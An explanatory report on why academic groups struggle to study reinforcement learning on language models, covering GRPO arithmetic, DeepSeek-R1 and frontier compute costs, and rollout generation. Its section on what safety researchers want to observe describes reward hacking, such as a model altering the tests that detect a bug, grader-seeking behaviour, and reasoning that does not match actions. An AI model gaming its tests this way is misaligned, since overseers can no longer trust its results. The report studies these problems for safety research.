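# Compute barriers to academic study of large-scale reinforcement learning on language models

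## What happens in a reinforcement learning run on a language model?

In reinforcement learning (RL), a language model produces answers, a program or another model scores them, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers first pretrain the model on a huge body of text and usually fine-tune it on worked examples before running RL. Much of the RL is on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result. On balance, RL now uses more computing power than pretraining, according to Nathan Lambert's *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (2026). Lambert worked on the openly documented Olmo models at the nonprofit Ai2 and now directs Trillium Labs.

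The algorithms behind these runs are public, but the means to run them at a leading company's scale mostly are not. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by people working at Meta, says that progress in RL depends on large-scale experimentation that "sidelines most of the academic community". *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) likewise describes complete, frontier-level work as moving out of reach as it requires more resources. This matters for AI safety because a model can also pick up unintended habits during RL, such as gaming the tests that score it. Judging how much outsiders can still learn requires some knowledge of what happens inside a run.

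### One training step

*RL Systems Mind the Gap* (Chen, Cheang and Patel, 2026) divides an RL system into a generator, an environment and a trainer. The generator is a set of chips that runs the current model. It takes a prompt, such as a competition problem with a numerical answer, and produces a group of attempts at it, usually 8 or 16. Each complete attempt, including its reasoning and any tool use, is a rollout. The software picks words with some randomness, so the attempts differ, and on a moderately difficult problem some will be right and some wrong.

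A verifier then scores every rollout. For the competition problem, it can be a few lines of code that compare the final answer with a stored one. For a programming task, it is usually a suite of tests. To run the model's code, the system starts a sandbox, a virtual computer isolated so that the code cannot affect anything else. An essay can't be checked in these ways, so another language model may judge it. The task, its tools and files, and its verifier together make up the environment.

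The text and its scores go to the trainer, a second group of chips that adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make the higher-scoring rollouts more likely. The trainer then sends the new weights back to the generator, so the next step starts with a slightly different model.

DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, illustrates the quantities involved. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, first trained a version called R1-Zero by running RL directly on a pretrained model. Each step used 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions, or 512 in all, and the run lasted 10,400 steps, for a total of about 5.3 million rollouts. The process departed slightly from the outline above. The system generated 8,192 rollouts at a time and split them across 16 successive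 updates, so the last update used text generated with slightly older weights. Many newer systems go further and run generation and training simultaneously.

Pretraining has no such loop, because the text already supplies the correct next token (a word or piece of a word) at every position, and the trainer adjusts the model towards it. In RL, as Chen and colleagues point out, the dataset holds only prompts, and the system has to make its own training signal. That signal is also much sparser. A 10,000-token document gives 10,000 small corrections in pretraining, while an R1-Zero rollout of the same length gives one score, essentially right or wrong. The trainer applies that score equally to every token, including any mistakes in a rollout that ended well.

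### From scores to updates

A correct answer is more worth reinforcing on a problem the model nearly always fails than on one it always solves, so training compares each rollout's score with how well the model would be expected to do. Proximal Policy Optimization, an older method, trains a second network of roughly the model's own size to predict how well an attempt will turn out. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm DeepSeek used and now the open-source standard, instead compares each rollout with the average for a group of rollouts on the same prompt. It needs no second network, which saves memory and computation.

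The quantity it computes is the advantage:

A = (r − m) / s

Here r is the rollout's reward, m is the mean reward of its group and s is the group's standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. If two of eight rollouts are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the mean is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct rollout has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each incorrect one has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. The advantages in a group always sum to zero.

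The same arithmetic for other groups of eight shows how strongly the formula favours the unusual result:

| Correct rollouts out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none in group | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none in group |

To turn advantages into an update, the trainer divides the probability of a rollout under the current weights by its probability under the weights that generated it. It multiplies this ratio by the advantage and adjusts the weights to increase the total across rollouts, which raises the probability of rollouts with positive advantages and lowers the rest. GRPO clips the ratio so that a single update gains nothing from moving it too far, and subtracts a penalty when the model drifts from a reference copy of itself. For R1-Zero the penalty was small, and DeepSeek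 replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps. Dividing by s seems to matter little, since Khatri and colleagues saw similar performance whether they divided by the group's standard deviation, by the whole batch's, or not at all.

In the top and bottom rows of the table, all eight rollouts pass or all eight fail, so every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, so programmers add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) Apart from the slight pull of the drift penalty, such a group teaches the model nothing, yet generating it takes just as much compute. In one run on coding tasks, Chen and colleagues found that on average 55% of the problems were solved by every rollout in the group.

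Hard problems waste effort in the same way. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of 16 independent rollouts will contain no successes about 85% of the time (0.99^16 ≈ 0.85). At a solve rate of 50%, all 16 rollouts succeed or all 16 fail in only about one group in 33,000. A problem may therefore be useless for training a weak model, useful for a better one and useless again for a strong one, so a set of tasks that suits one model may not suit another.

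### What a public recipe contains

A public recipe is a published description of an RL method, including its algorithm and settings and sometimes its code and data. One example is the recipe for DeepSeek-R1, which guided many researchers. One of them called the model "quite influential" in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025).

Guo and colleagues give the full GRPO objective, along with the learning rate, the numbers of questions and rollouts per step, the length limits and the strength of the drift penalty. They explain that R1-Zero received equally weighted rewards for giving a correct answer and for putting its reasoning and answer between the right tags. They did not use neural networks to score reasoning tasks because they had seen models exploit such scorers in large runs. They also describe the stages that led from R1-Zero to R1. DeepSeek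 fine-tuned the pretrained model on a few thousand example solutions in a conversational style, ran RL, fine-tuned again on about 800,000 samples, and ran a second round of RL that added rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. Their supplement breaks down the training questions by subject, explains how the team used an older model to write test cases for programming problems, and puts the cost of training at $294,000.

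DeepSeek released the weights of R1 and R1-Zero, six smaller models trained on R1's output, code for running the models, and a sample of the data. The release does not include training code or the full set of questions with their verifiers, so outsiders cannot rebuild the environments. For three intermediate versions, Dev1 to Dev3, DeepSeek published only benchmark scores. Dev1 solved 59.0% of the problems on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, compared with 77.9% for R1-Zero. Guo and colleagues attribute the lower score to the small size of the first fine-tuning set. They may well be right, but nobody outside the company can run Dev1 to check.

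Published recipes usually leave out failed runs, but DeepSeek's supplement describes two approaches that the team abandoned. One scored individual reasoning steps, and the other searched through partial answers much as a Go program searches through moves. The descriptions take up only a few paragraphs and include no curves or settings that another group could compare with its own. The account of the infrastructure explains how the modules for generation, scoring and training take turns in the chips' memory, but it also omits most of the settings.

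Some of the published numbers are also hard to reconcile. Guo and colleagues equate 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, or 332,800 questions, with 1.6 passes through the data. That implies a set of about 208,000 questions, but the supplement lists roughly 80,000 reasoning prompts. There may be a simple explanation, such as R1-Zero having been trained on a different set, but anyone repeating the run would have to guess what it is.

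Post-training recipes have grown more complicated since R1. In 2026, several developers use RL to train specialist models, such as one for mathematics and another for coding, and then merge them by training a single general model to match their outputs. In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, Lambert said that even a fully detailed recipe is "definitely still hard to modify and study".

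### What safety researchers want to observe

A recipe and a final score leave out most of the training dynamics, meaning how a model's abilities and behaviour change from step to step. According to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), the finer dynamics within the RL stage "remain largely unexplored". Much of what interests safety researchers is in these dynamics.

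Researchers want to know, among other things, when reward hacking appears. Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task as intended. For example, a model that fails to fix a bug might alter the test that detects it. DeepSeek's team found a milder case, plotted in the supplement to their paper. When a neural network scored answers for helpfulness, the reward kept rising over several hundred steps while the model's results on competitive programming problems got worse.

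They also want to know whether the reasoning a model writes out before it answers still reflects what it does. If that text is reliable, reading it is an easy way to spot problems. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by the safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, cautions that a model can act on a belief about its grader without ever writing the belief down, and that the reasoning often doesn't clearly match the action that follows. Training can also shape the text directly. R1 tends to write "I" where R1-Zero wrote "we" or avoided the first person. R1's developers warn in the supplement that such vivid patterns mainly reflect their own engineering and may win more trust from users than is warranted.

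RL can also amplify or suppress traits that the reward does not target, which *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) calls "trait hitchhiking". The advantage formula shows how this could happen. If, in the earlier example of eight rollouts, both correct ones and one of the six incorrect ones also contain overconfident claims, the advantages of the three overconfident rollouts add up to about +2.9, and those of the other five to about −2.9. The update therefore tends to favour overconfidence, although no verifier scored it. Soubki and colleagues derive the general rule and find that it is the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how the average of a trait changes under selection. The equation's estimates closely tracked the changes they sampled in models trained with GRPO.

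Whether a trait learned on one kind of task also appears on others is a separate question, and such spread need not be bad. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI study whether RL on beneficial traits such as truthfulness and fairness in realistic situations carries over to situations outside the training set. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) describes a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common.

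Studying the finished model is enough for some purposes. For example, anyone can download R1 and test whether it cheats. But DeepSeek saw the helpfulness reward lead to hacking during training, so it used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's second round of RL. It released the model trained this way, but not the weights that showed the hacking.

Good behaviour in a finished model is also ambiguous. Højmark and colleagues point out that when the grader rewards what the developers intended, a model that pursues the grader's approval acts the same as one that pursues the developers' intent. They had intermediate checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from a run of OpenAI's o3 model, so they could watch the tendency to side with the grader grow during training. Ai2 had published checkpoints of Olmo 3 from before and after RL, so an outside researcher, vigji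 (2026), could try the same test in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, and did not find the effect there.

Researchers also can't tell from the final weights whether RL created a behaviour or brought out one that was already there. DeepSeek pretrained R1's base model on web pages that included many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have picked up some of its reasoning habits from them. To address this, according to the supplement, the team ran about 10,000 steps of RL on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model released before OpenAI's first reasoning model. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. This is decent evidence that RL can produce the gain without reasoning habits learned from OpenAI's models, but the team needed a second training run to get it.

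Even a complete record of a run may not show what caused a change in the model's behavior. In R1-Zero, the word "wait", which the model writes when it goes back over its own reasoning, was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. DeepSeek's team take this as a sign that different forms of reflection emerge at different stages of training. But at about step 8,200 they also doubled the maximum length of a rollout, from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and they report that this made responses much longer. Longer responses have more room for "wait", so the higher limit may have contributed to the spike. Researchers could test this by continuing training from a checkpoint saved just before the change, with the old limit in place. DeepSeek presumably has such a checkpoint, but an outsider would have to repeat the first 8,200 steps to get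 one.

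## How large are frontier runs, and how much compute do outside researchers have?

Repeating the first 8,200 steps of R1-Zero would take somewhat under 80,000 GPU-hours, based on the average per step over the whole run. A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that does most AI training. At a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost just under $160,000. A large university laboratory might raise that for a project it cared about, but a doctoral student almost certainly could not. The leading companies spend far more, though how much more depends on whether one counts a single RL run, a whole model or all the research behind it.

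### What DeepSeek-R1 cost

Companies rarely publish how much compute they use for RL, so DeepSeek's figures are a useful starting point. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 512 H800 chips for about 198 hours. It then trained R1 on the same number of chips for about 80 hours, and used another 5,000 GPU-hours to create fine-tuning data. The H800 is a version of Nvidia's H100 for the Chinese market, with the same peak speed but slower memory and slower links between chips.

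| Item | Chips × hours | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 512 × 198 | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Fine-tuning data | not given | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 512 × 80 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The $2 is an assumed rental price, so the last column estimates what renting the chips would cost. Guo and colleagues describe R1's training as taking "about 4 days, or roughly 80 hours", but four full days are 96 hours. Using 96 hours would add about $16,000.

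Press accounts have muddled these numbers. A Reuters story published by CTV News, *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*, reports that R1 trained for "a total of 80 hours" on the 512 chips, which cost only $82,000 at DeepSeek's price. Most of the $294,000 went to R1-Zero, which DeepSeek used to produce training examples for R1.

R1-Zero's training run was expensive only because it needed 5.3 million rollouts. Each rollout took an average of 69 seconds of one chip's time, including its share of the training, and cost just under four cents.

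The largest item missing from the $294,000 is the pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* notes the omission and mentions outside estimates for V3 ranging from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars. The final pretraining run cost much less. DeepSeek needed about 180,000 H800-hours per trillion tokens and used 14.8 trillion tokens. From these figures, *What went into training DeepSeek-R1*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing trends, calculates 2.66 million GPU-hours, or $5.3 million at the same $2 per GPU-hour. The higher estimates presumably include chip purchases, staff or earlier experiments.

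DeepSeek's total also excludes the cost of preparing for the RL runs. DeepSeek first tried its methods on a 30-billion-parameter model, using older A100 chips, and says the promising results gave it the confidence to scale up to the full model. It has not published the cost of that work or of the approaches it abandoned. An outsider starting from the released V3 weights does not have to spend the $5.3 million, but would probably still have to do some of the preparation.

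### How much RL has grown since then

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's RL took about 4% as many GPU-hours as DeepSeek-V3's pretraining. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* estimates that reasoning training for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, used less than 10% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o. Epoch estimated that reasoning training was growing roughly tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pretraining.

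Growth at that pace could not last long. If RL starts at a tenth of pretraining compute, a single tenfold increase makes the two equal. After that, RL can grow only as fast as a company adds chips or takes them from other work. Early increases did reach that size. Khatri and colleagues cite a more than tenfold rise in RL compute from o1 to OpenAI's later model o3, and a similar rise from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4. These figures are ratios and don't give the size of any of the four runs.

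Chinese developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, have disclosed more. In 2025 MiniMax reported that it had trained its M1 model with RL on 512 H800s in three weeks, at a rental cost of $534,700. That is about 258,000 GPU-hours, two and a half times as many as R1-Zero used on the same number of chips. In December 2025 DeepSeek reported that the post-training budget for its V3.2 model, which covers some fine-tuning as well as RL, was more than 10% of the pretraining cost. If that percentage is based on V3's 2.66 million GPU-hours, the budget was more than 266,000 GPU-hours.

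Only outside estimates are available for the leading American companies. In November 2026, Lambert showed an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis of how Anthropic and OpenAI divide their combined compute. It has post-training and RL rising from 5% of the total in the first quarter of 2024 to 55% in the fourth quarter of 2026, and pretraining falling from 67% to 7%. The later quarters are projections, and the exact percentages are less reliable than the direction of the change. The percentages also cover everything the two companies do with their chips, including serving customers, so they don't show how the compute for any one model is divided.

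Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's total computing power also grew, from the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025, and projects about fourfold growth again in 2026. Applying SemiAnalysis's shares to these totals suggests, very roughly, that post-training would have gone from about 5,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 3.7 million at the end of 2026, a rise of several hundredfold, and pretraining from 67,000 to nearly 480,000. This assumes that OpenAI divides its chips as the two companies do together, which may be quite inaccurate. Still, it suggests that pretraining has kept growing in absolute terms even as its share fell sharply.

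Data that Anthropic released on 4 December 2026 show part of the reason for the shift. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports the company's pretraining loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts text before any RL. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, but they scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on Anthropic's internal capabilities index, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

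OpenAI's models show the same thing more clearly. GPT-4o and o1 had almost identical losses, but o1 scored 142.5 on the index and GPT-4o scored 127. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better loss than o3 but scored lower, 137 to 149. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), the companies measure loss on different text and the index scores come from different test settings, so comparisons within one company are safer than comparisons between the two. The figures also don't separate RL from other post-training. Still, an outsider who studied only pretraining would miss most of what changed between these models.

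### How large is a whole frontier model?

According to 机器之心, Kaplan and his fellow co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed, along with the loss curve, that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10^26 operations in total to train, and in many cases far fewer. An operation is a single addition or multiplication. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, relays a clarification from McCandlish that this figure includes RL.

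Turning operations into GPU-hours requires an assumption about how efficiently the chips run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use a formula that amounts to this:

GPU-hours = operations / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600)

An H800 or H100 has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second at the usual 16-bit precision. At that speed, 10^26 operations would take 28 million GPU-hours. Denain and Wu assume that pretraining runs achieve 15% to 35% of peak speed (their utilisation), which raises the total to between 80 million and 187 million GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, this is about $160 million to $375 million.

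DeepSeek-V3 provides a check on the formula. A common rule of thumb is that pretraining takes six operations per parameter per token, counting only the parameters active for each token. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, so 10^26 operations equals about 30 such runs. At 2.66 million GPU-hours each, they would take about 80 million GPU-hours, which is at the efficient end of the range. Faster 8-bit arithmetic reduced V3's GPU-hours somewhat, so a run at 16-bit precision might well need more.

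RL makes the conversion much less certain. Utilisation is lower because much of the work is text generation, which uses the chips' arithmetic units poorly. Denain and Wu give 5% to 20% for RL in the body of their article but 1% to 10% in its appendix. Suppose that a model at the 10^26 ceiling spent half its operations on pretraining at 25% utilisation and half on RL at 10%. Pretraining would take 56 million GPU-hours and RL 140 million, for a total of 197 million, costing about $390 million. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would need 82 days. If RL ran at 5% instead, the RL half alone would take 281 million GPU-hours. Counting operations can therefore greatly understate RL's share of the cost.

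These figures are all converted from an upper limit, and many Claude models are well below it. In early 2025 Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick, in a note reproduced by Willison (2025), that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. At $2 an hour, $30 million buys 15 million GPU-hours, which is about a hundred times the published total for R1 but less than six times the GPU-hours used to pretrain V3.

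However, "most" allows exceptions. In the replies to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov notes that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10^26 without contradicting the statement. He works through an example in which Fable 5 took three times as much. This is an informed outsider's guess, but the disclosure doesn't rule it out.

Even if the disclosure means that the best models need less compute than people had assumed, universities may still be far from the frontier. Kaplan argues that a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 operations, because better algorithms now account for so much of the progress. He adds that compute may still be the most important resource in AI research, since developers need so much of it for experiments, synthetic data and RL. A university that obtained enough GPU-hours for one such run would still lack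 the experiments Anthropic used to work out how to do it.

### The research behind the final run

Denain and Wu estimate the cost of this other work by comparing what three companies spent on compute for research and development with the estimated cost of the final training runs, which produced the models the companies released.

| Company | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs | Approximate cost of final runs |
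|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

For every dollar on final runs, the companies spent between about $3.40 and $9.40 on everything else, including experiments at various scales, synthetic data and unreleased models. The two Chinese companies' spending figures come from their filings to sell shares in Hong Kong, so they are more reliable than most numbers in this field. The final-run figures are less certain because Denain and Wu estimated them from the number of operations each model probably took, using the same uncertain utilisation rates as above. A single video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's estimated final-run cost, and could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million.

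The shares also measure spending, not operations. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, because jobs fail, wait for each other or stop for debugging. The final runs therefore probably made up a larger share of operations than of spending. Spending is the relevant measure for an outside researcher, since a cloud provider charges for idle chips too.

Outsiders might be able to avoid most of the compute needed for experiments by copying what works. Denain and Wu consider a version of this idea for companies behind the frontier, which can learn from publications, rumours and the outputs of better models. If this is right, such companies should devote a larger share of their R&D compute to final runs. MiniMax fits the prediction but Z.ai doesn't, and Denain and Wu decline to draw a conclusion from only three companies.

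The idea applies less to safety research. A company catching up needs only one successful run that produces a good model. Someone who wants to know why a model began to game its tests needs several runs, to vary the training and see what changes. A modest experiment with runs of R1-Zero's size would compare two versions of the reward, with three runs of each to separate the effect of the reward from chance. The six runs would use about 608,000 GPU-hours and cost $1.2 million, before any pilot work.

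### What universities and nonprofits have

*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 researchers at 35 institutions about the hardware available to them. They typically had access to between one and eight GPUs for days or weeks at a time. The survey is small, and chips have changed quickly in the two years since, so it is better evidence about 2024 than about 2026.

More encouragingly, Khandelwal and colleagues also worked out that an academic group could reproduce Pythia-1B, a small open model, on four GPUs in 18 days. Its developers had pretrained it on 64 older GPUs in three days, so the reproduction would use well under half the GPU-hours. Careful engineering and longer training runs can make up for a fair amount of missing hardware, at least at that size.

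Eight GPUs running continuously for two weeks can't complete a training run of R1's size. They provide 2,688 GPU-hours, less than 2% of R1's published total, and would need a little over two years, about half the length of a doctorate, to provide all of it.

Some institutions have far more compute. The Kempner Institute at Harvard has a cluster of about 1,100 GPUs, more than twice as many as DeepSeek used for R1. If each were equivalent to an H800, the cluster could supply R1's 147,000 GPU-hours in under six days. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, enough to supply the same number of GPU-hours in about five minutes.

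Ai2, a nonprofit laboratory, works with hardware on roughly this scale. It pretrained Olmo 3 on up to 1,024 H100s. For Olmo 3.1, in December 2025, it continued its best RL run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs. The extension took about 113,000 GPU-hours, or $226,000 at $2 an hour. That is slightly more than DeepSeek used for all of R1-Zero, the best-known RL run of January 2025. Ai2's model was much smaller, with 32 billion parameters to R1-Zero's 671 billion, so the same chips could generate many more rollouts.

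The next table compares the compute used in the runs with the capacity of a 1,100-GPU cluster and a single eight-GPU machine. It assumes that every chip is as fast as an H800 and is used for nothing else.

| Run | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour | Time on 1,100 GPUs | Time on 8 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, RL only | 101,000 | $202,000 | 4 days | 1.4 years |
| Olmo 3.1, extra RL only | 113,000 | $226,000 | 4 days | 1.6 years |
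| DeepSeek-R1, published total | 147,000 | $294,000 | 6 days | 2.1 years |
| MiniMax-M1, RL only | 258,000 | $516,000 | 10 days | 3.7 years |
| DeepSeek-V3, pretraining | 2.66 million | $5.3 million | 3.3 months | 38 years |
| 10^26 operations, at 35% to 15% utilisation | 80 to 187 million | $160 to $375 million | 8 to 19 years | over 1,000 years |

Every row of the fourth column except the last looks manageable, but only for a project that has the whole cluster, and at a university many groups share it. If 50 projects divided 1,100 GPUs equally, each would have 22, and one project would need about nine months to match R1's total compute. The six-run experiment described above would need the entire cluster for 23 days. A director might approve that once for an unusually important project, but it seems unlikely to become routine.

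Ai2 is in a different position because it exists largely to build and publish models, so it can give a few projects most of its chips. But a three-week run on 224 GPUs is a serious commitment for it, and comparing several such runs takes several times as much compute. OpenAI, by contrast, expected to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to testimony from its president, Greg Brockman, that Epoch AI cites. At that rate, OpenAI would spend R1's $294,000 in about three minutes.

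Dividing GPU-hours by the number of chips also leaves out memory. R1 has 671 billion parameters, so its weights take up about 671 gigabytes even at one byte each. Eight H100s have 80 gigabytes each, or 640 in total, which is too little for the weights alone. Ordinary training also needs room for several more sets of numbers of similar size. The two-year estimate in the last column is therefore not achievable for R1, and someone with eight GPUs has to choose a smaller model however long they can wait.

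Researchers with enough money can rent chips instead of sharing them. Most of the world's AI chips are outside the frontier companies. Epoch estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had only about 20% to 30% of operational AI compute at the end of 2025. At $2 per GPU-hour, a researcher with a $300,000 grant could in principle have rented 512 chips and paid for R1's published GPU-hours. But Epoch reported in May 2026 that GPU-hour prices had risen by about 30% during the year, and considered demand from OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause. At $2.60, R1's GPU-hours would cost $383,000.

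## Why does generating rollouts cost so much?

Most of the GPU-hours in an RL run go to generating rollouts rather than updating the model. For its largest RL job on MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model with a trillion parameters, Microsoft AI (2026) assigned 4,096 chips to generating text and only 768 to training on it. Any large reduction in a run's compute therefore has to come mainly from generation. Generation takes so much compute partly because of how language models produce text, and partly because much of that text never helps to train the model.

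### One token at a time

The trainer can process thousands of tokens in parallel because the text is already written. The generator has to produce tokens one at a time because each depends on the ones before it, so a rollout of 32,000 tokens requires running the model 32,000 times in a row.

Generating one rollout at a time leaves most of a chip's computing capacity unused, because the chip spends most of its time fetching the model's weights from memory. The H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory, can do roughly 400 arithmetic operations in the time it takes to fetch one 16-bit weight, but generating a token takes only two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. Servers therefore generate many rollouts at once, fetching each weight once and using it for all of them. About 200 at a time would keep the arithmetic units busy in a simple model. Many large models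 need more, because each token passes through only a small part of the network.

How many rollouts a server can write at once depends mainly on its memory, and long rollouts take up a great deal of it.

### The key-value cache

At every layer of the model, an operation called attention lets the current token draw on earlier ones. For each earlier token, the layer needs a key, which determines how relevant that token is, and a value, which holds the information it contributes. Computing all of these again for every new token would be hopelessly slow, so the server stores them. This stored data is the key-value cache, and it grows with every token:

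bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number × tokens

The 2 is there because each token has both a key and a value. Heads are copies of the attention operation that run in parallel within a layer. According to its published configuration, Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 94 layers with 4 key-value heads each and 128 numbers per head. With two bytes per number, one token takes up

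2 × 94 × 4 × 128 × 2 = 192,512 bytes

A rollout of 32,000 tokens then needs about 6.2 gigabytes of cache, and one of 128,000 tokens needs about 24.6 gigabytes. The text of the longer rollout would fit in about half a megabyte. Alibaba had already shrunk the cache by making 64 attention heads share four sets of keys and values. If each head had its own set, the cache for the longer rollout would be 16 times larger, or 394 gigabytes.

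Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-235B with 24 copies of the model generating text, each on eight H200s. Eight H200s have 1,128 gigabytes of memory. At one byte each, the weights take up 235 gigabytes, which leaves about 893 for the cache. The table shows how many rollouts would fit in the cache if all of them had reached the same length.

| Tokens per rollout | Cache per rollout | Rollouts on 8 H200s | Rollouts on all 192 |
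|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 1.5 GB | 580 | 13,900 |
| 32,000 | 6.2 GB | 145 | 3,500 |
| 128,000 | 24.6 GB | 36 | 860 |

In practice, fewer full-length rollouts would fit, because the software needs some working space. Splitting four key-value heads across eight chips also usually means storing each head twice, which would halve the figures in the last two columns. But rollouts start short and many finish well before the limit, so the average length matters more than the maximum. Storing the cache at one byte per number would also double the capacity.

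Long rollouts also reduce the number of tokens the chips generate per second. When the memory is full, the chips have to read almost all of it to add one token to each rollout. An H200 can read its 141 gigabytes in about 29 milliseconds at best. In that time, the eight chips add 145 tokens if the rollouts are 32,000 tokens long, but only 36 if they are 128,000 tokens long, so output drops from about 4,900 tokens a second to 1,200. Each of the longer rollouts also needs four times as many tokens, so the number finished per hour drops by a factor of about 16. As long as the cache is the main constraint, the chip time needed per rollout grows with roughly the square of its length.

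Model designers can reduce the cache further. MAI-Thinking-1 relies heavily on sliding-window attention, in which a layer uses only a limited stretch of recent text, so the server can delete older keys and values. Even so, Microsoft AI found that cache memory was the main bottleneck when the model wrote long answers in one go. To save compute early in training, it limited rollouts to 8,000 tokens, then repeatedly doubled the limit until it reached 128,000. This seems sensible because a weak model rarely makes good use of a long answer, although the limit can affect the final model's quality.

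### Tasks that take an hour or more

Many rollouts now include long stretches of work with tools. Lambert shows a Microsoft AI chart of how long a million rollouts took, all from one day of a production run. A turn here is a stretch of writing that ends when the model calls a tool or gives its final answer.

| Task | Median duration | Turns |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 2 minutes | 1 |
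| Questions about images | 2 minutes | 1 |
| Mathematics and science | 7 minutes | 1 |
| Tool use | 12 minutes | 13 |
| Competitive programming | 34 minutes | 1 |
| Web research | 51 minutes | 89 |
| Web development | 58 minutes | 104 |
| Software engineering | 93 minutes | 249 |

The software engineering figures work out to about 22 seconds per turn, including tool execution time. Long reasoning alone can also make a rollout slow, since competitive programming takes 34 minutes without any tools.

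The longer each rollout takes, the more rollouts a system has to keep in progress at once to finish the same number in a day. To finish a million a day, it needs about 4,900 in progress if each takes 7 minutes, and about 65,000 if each takes 93 minutes. Each has its own cache, and each coding rollout also needs a sandbox.

When a rollout uses tools, the model needs the whole conversation so far to continue after each tool output. If the server reprocessed the conversation at every turn, then over 249 turns of equal length it would process 125 times as many tokens as the conversation contains. Servers avoid this by keeping the cache between turns. Microsoft AI reports that the earlier text was already stored for 97% to 98% of lookups in its production runs. But a rollout can then take up memory while the model waits for a test suite to finish. For a run with frequent tool calls, Chen and colleagues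 gave each server an extra terabyte of space for the cache.

### Many attempts, and waiting for the slowest

Some tasks need far more than the usual 8 or 16 rollouts per prompt. Chen and colleagues mention using 64 for writing low-level GPU code, where a larger group of rollouts gives a stronger signal.

Microsoft AI generates up to 128 rollouts per problem, but screens problems first. The system generates 16 rollouts and continues only if between 5% and 80% of them succeed. It then generates another 128 and uses the problem for training only if 10% to 80% of those succeed. A problem that the model never solves therefore uses 16 rollouts instead of 128.

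The screen still lets through some useless problems. If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, it has about a 56% chance of at least one success in the first 16 attempts, which is enough to continue. But typically only six or seven of the next 128 attempts will succeed, and the second filter requires at least 13, so the system will nearly always throw all 128 away.

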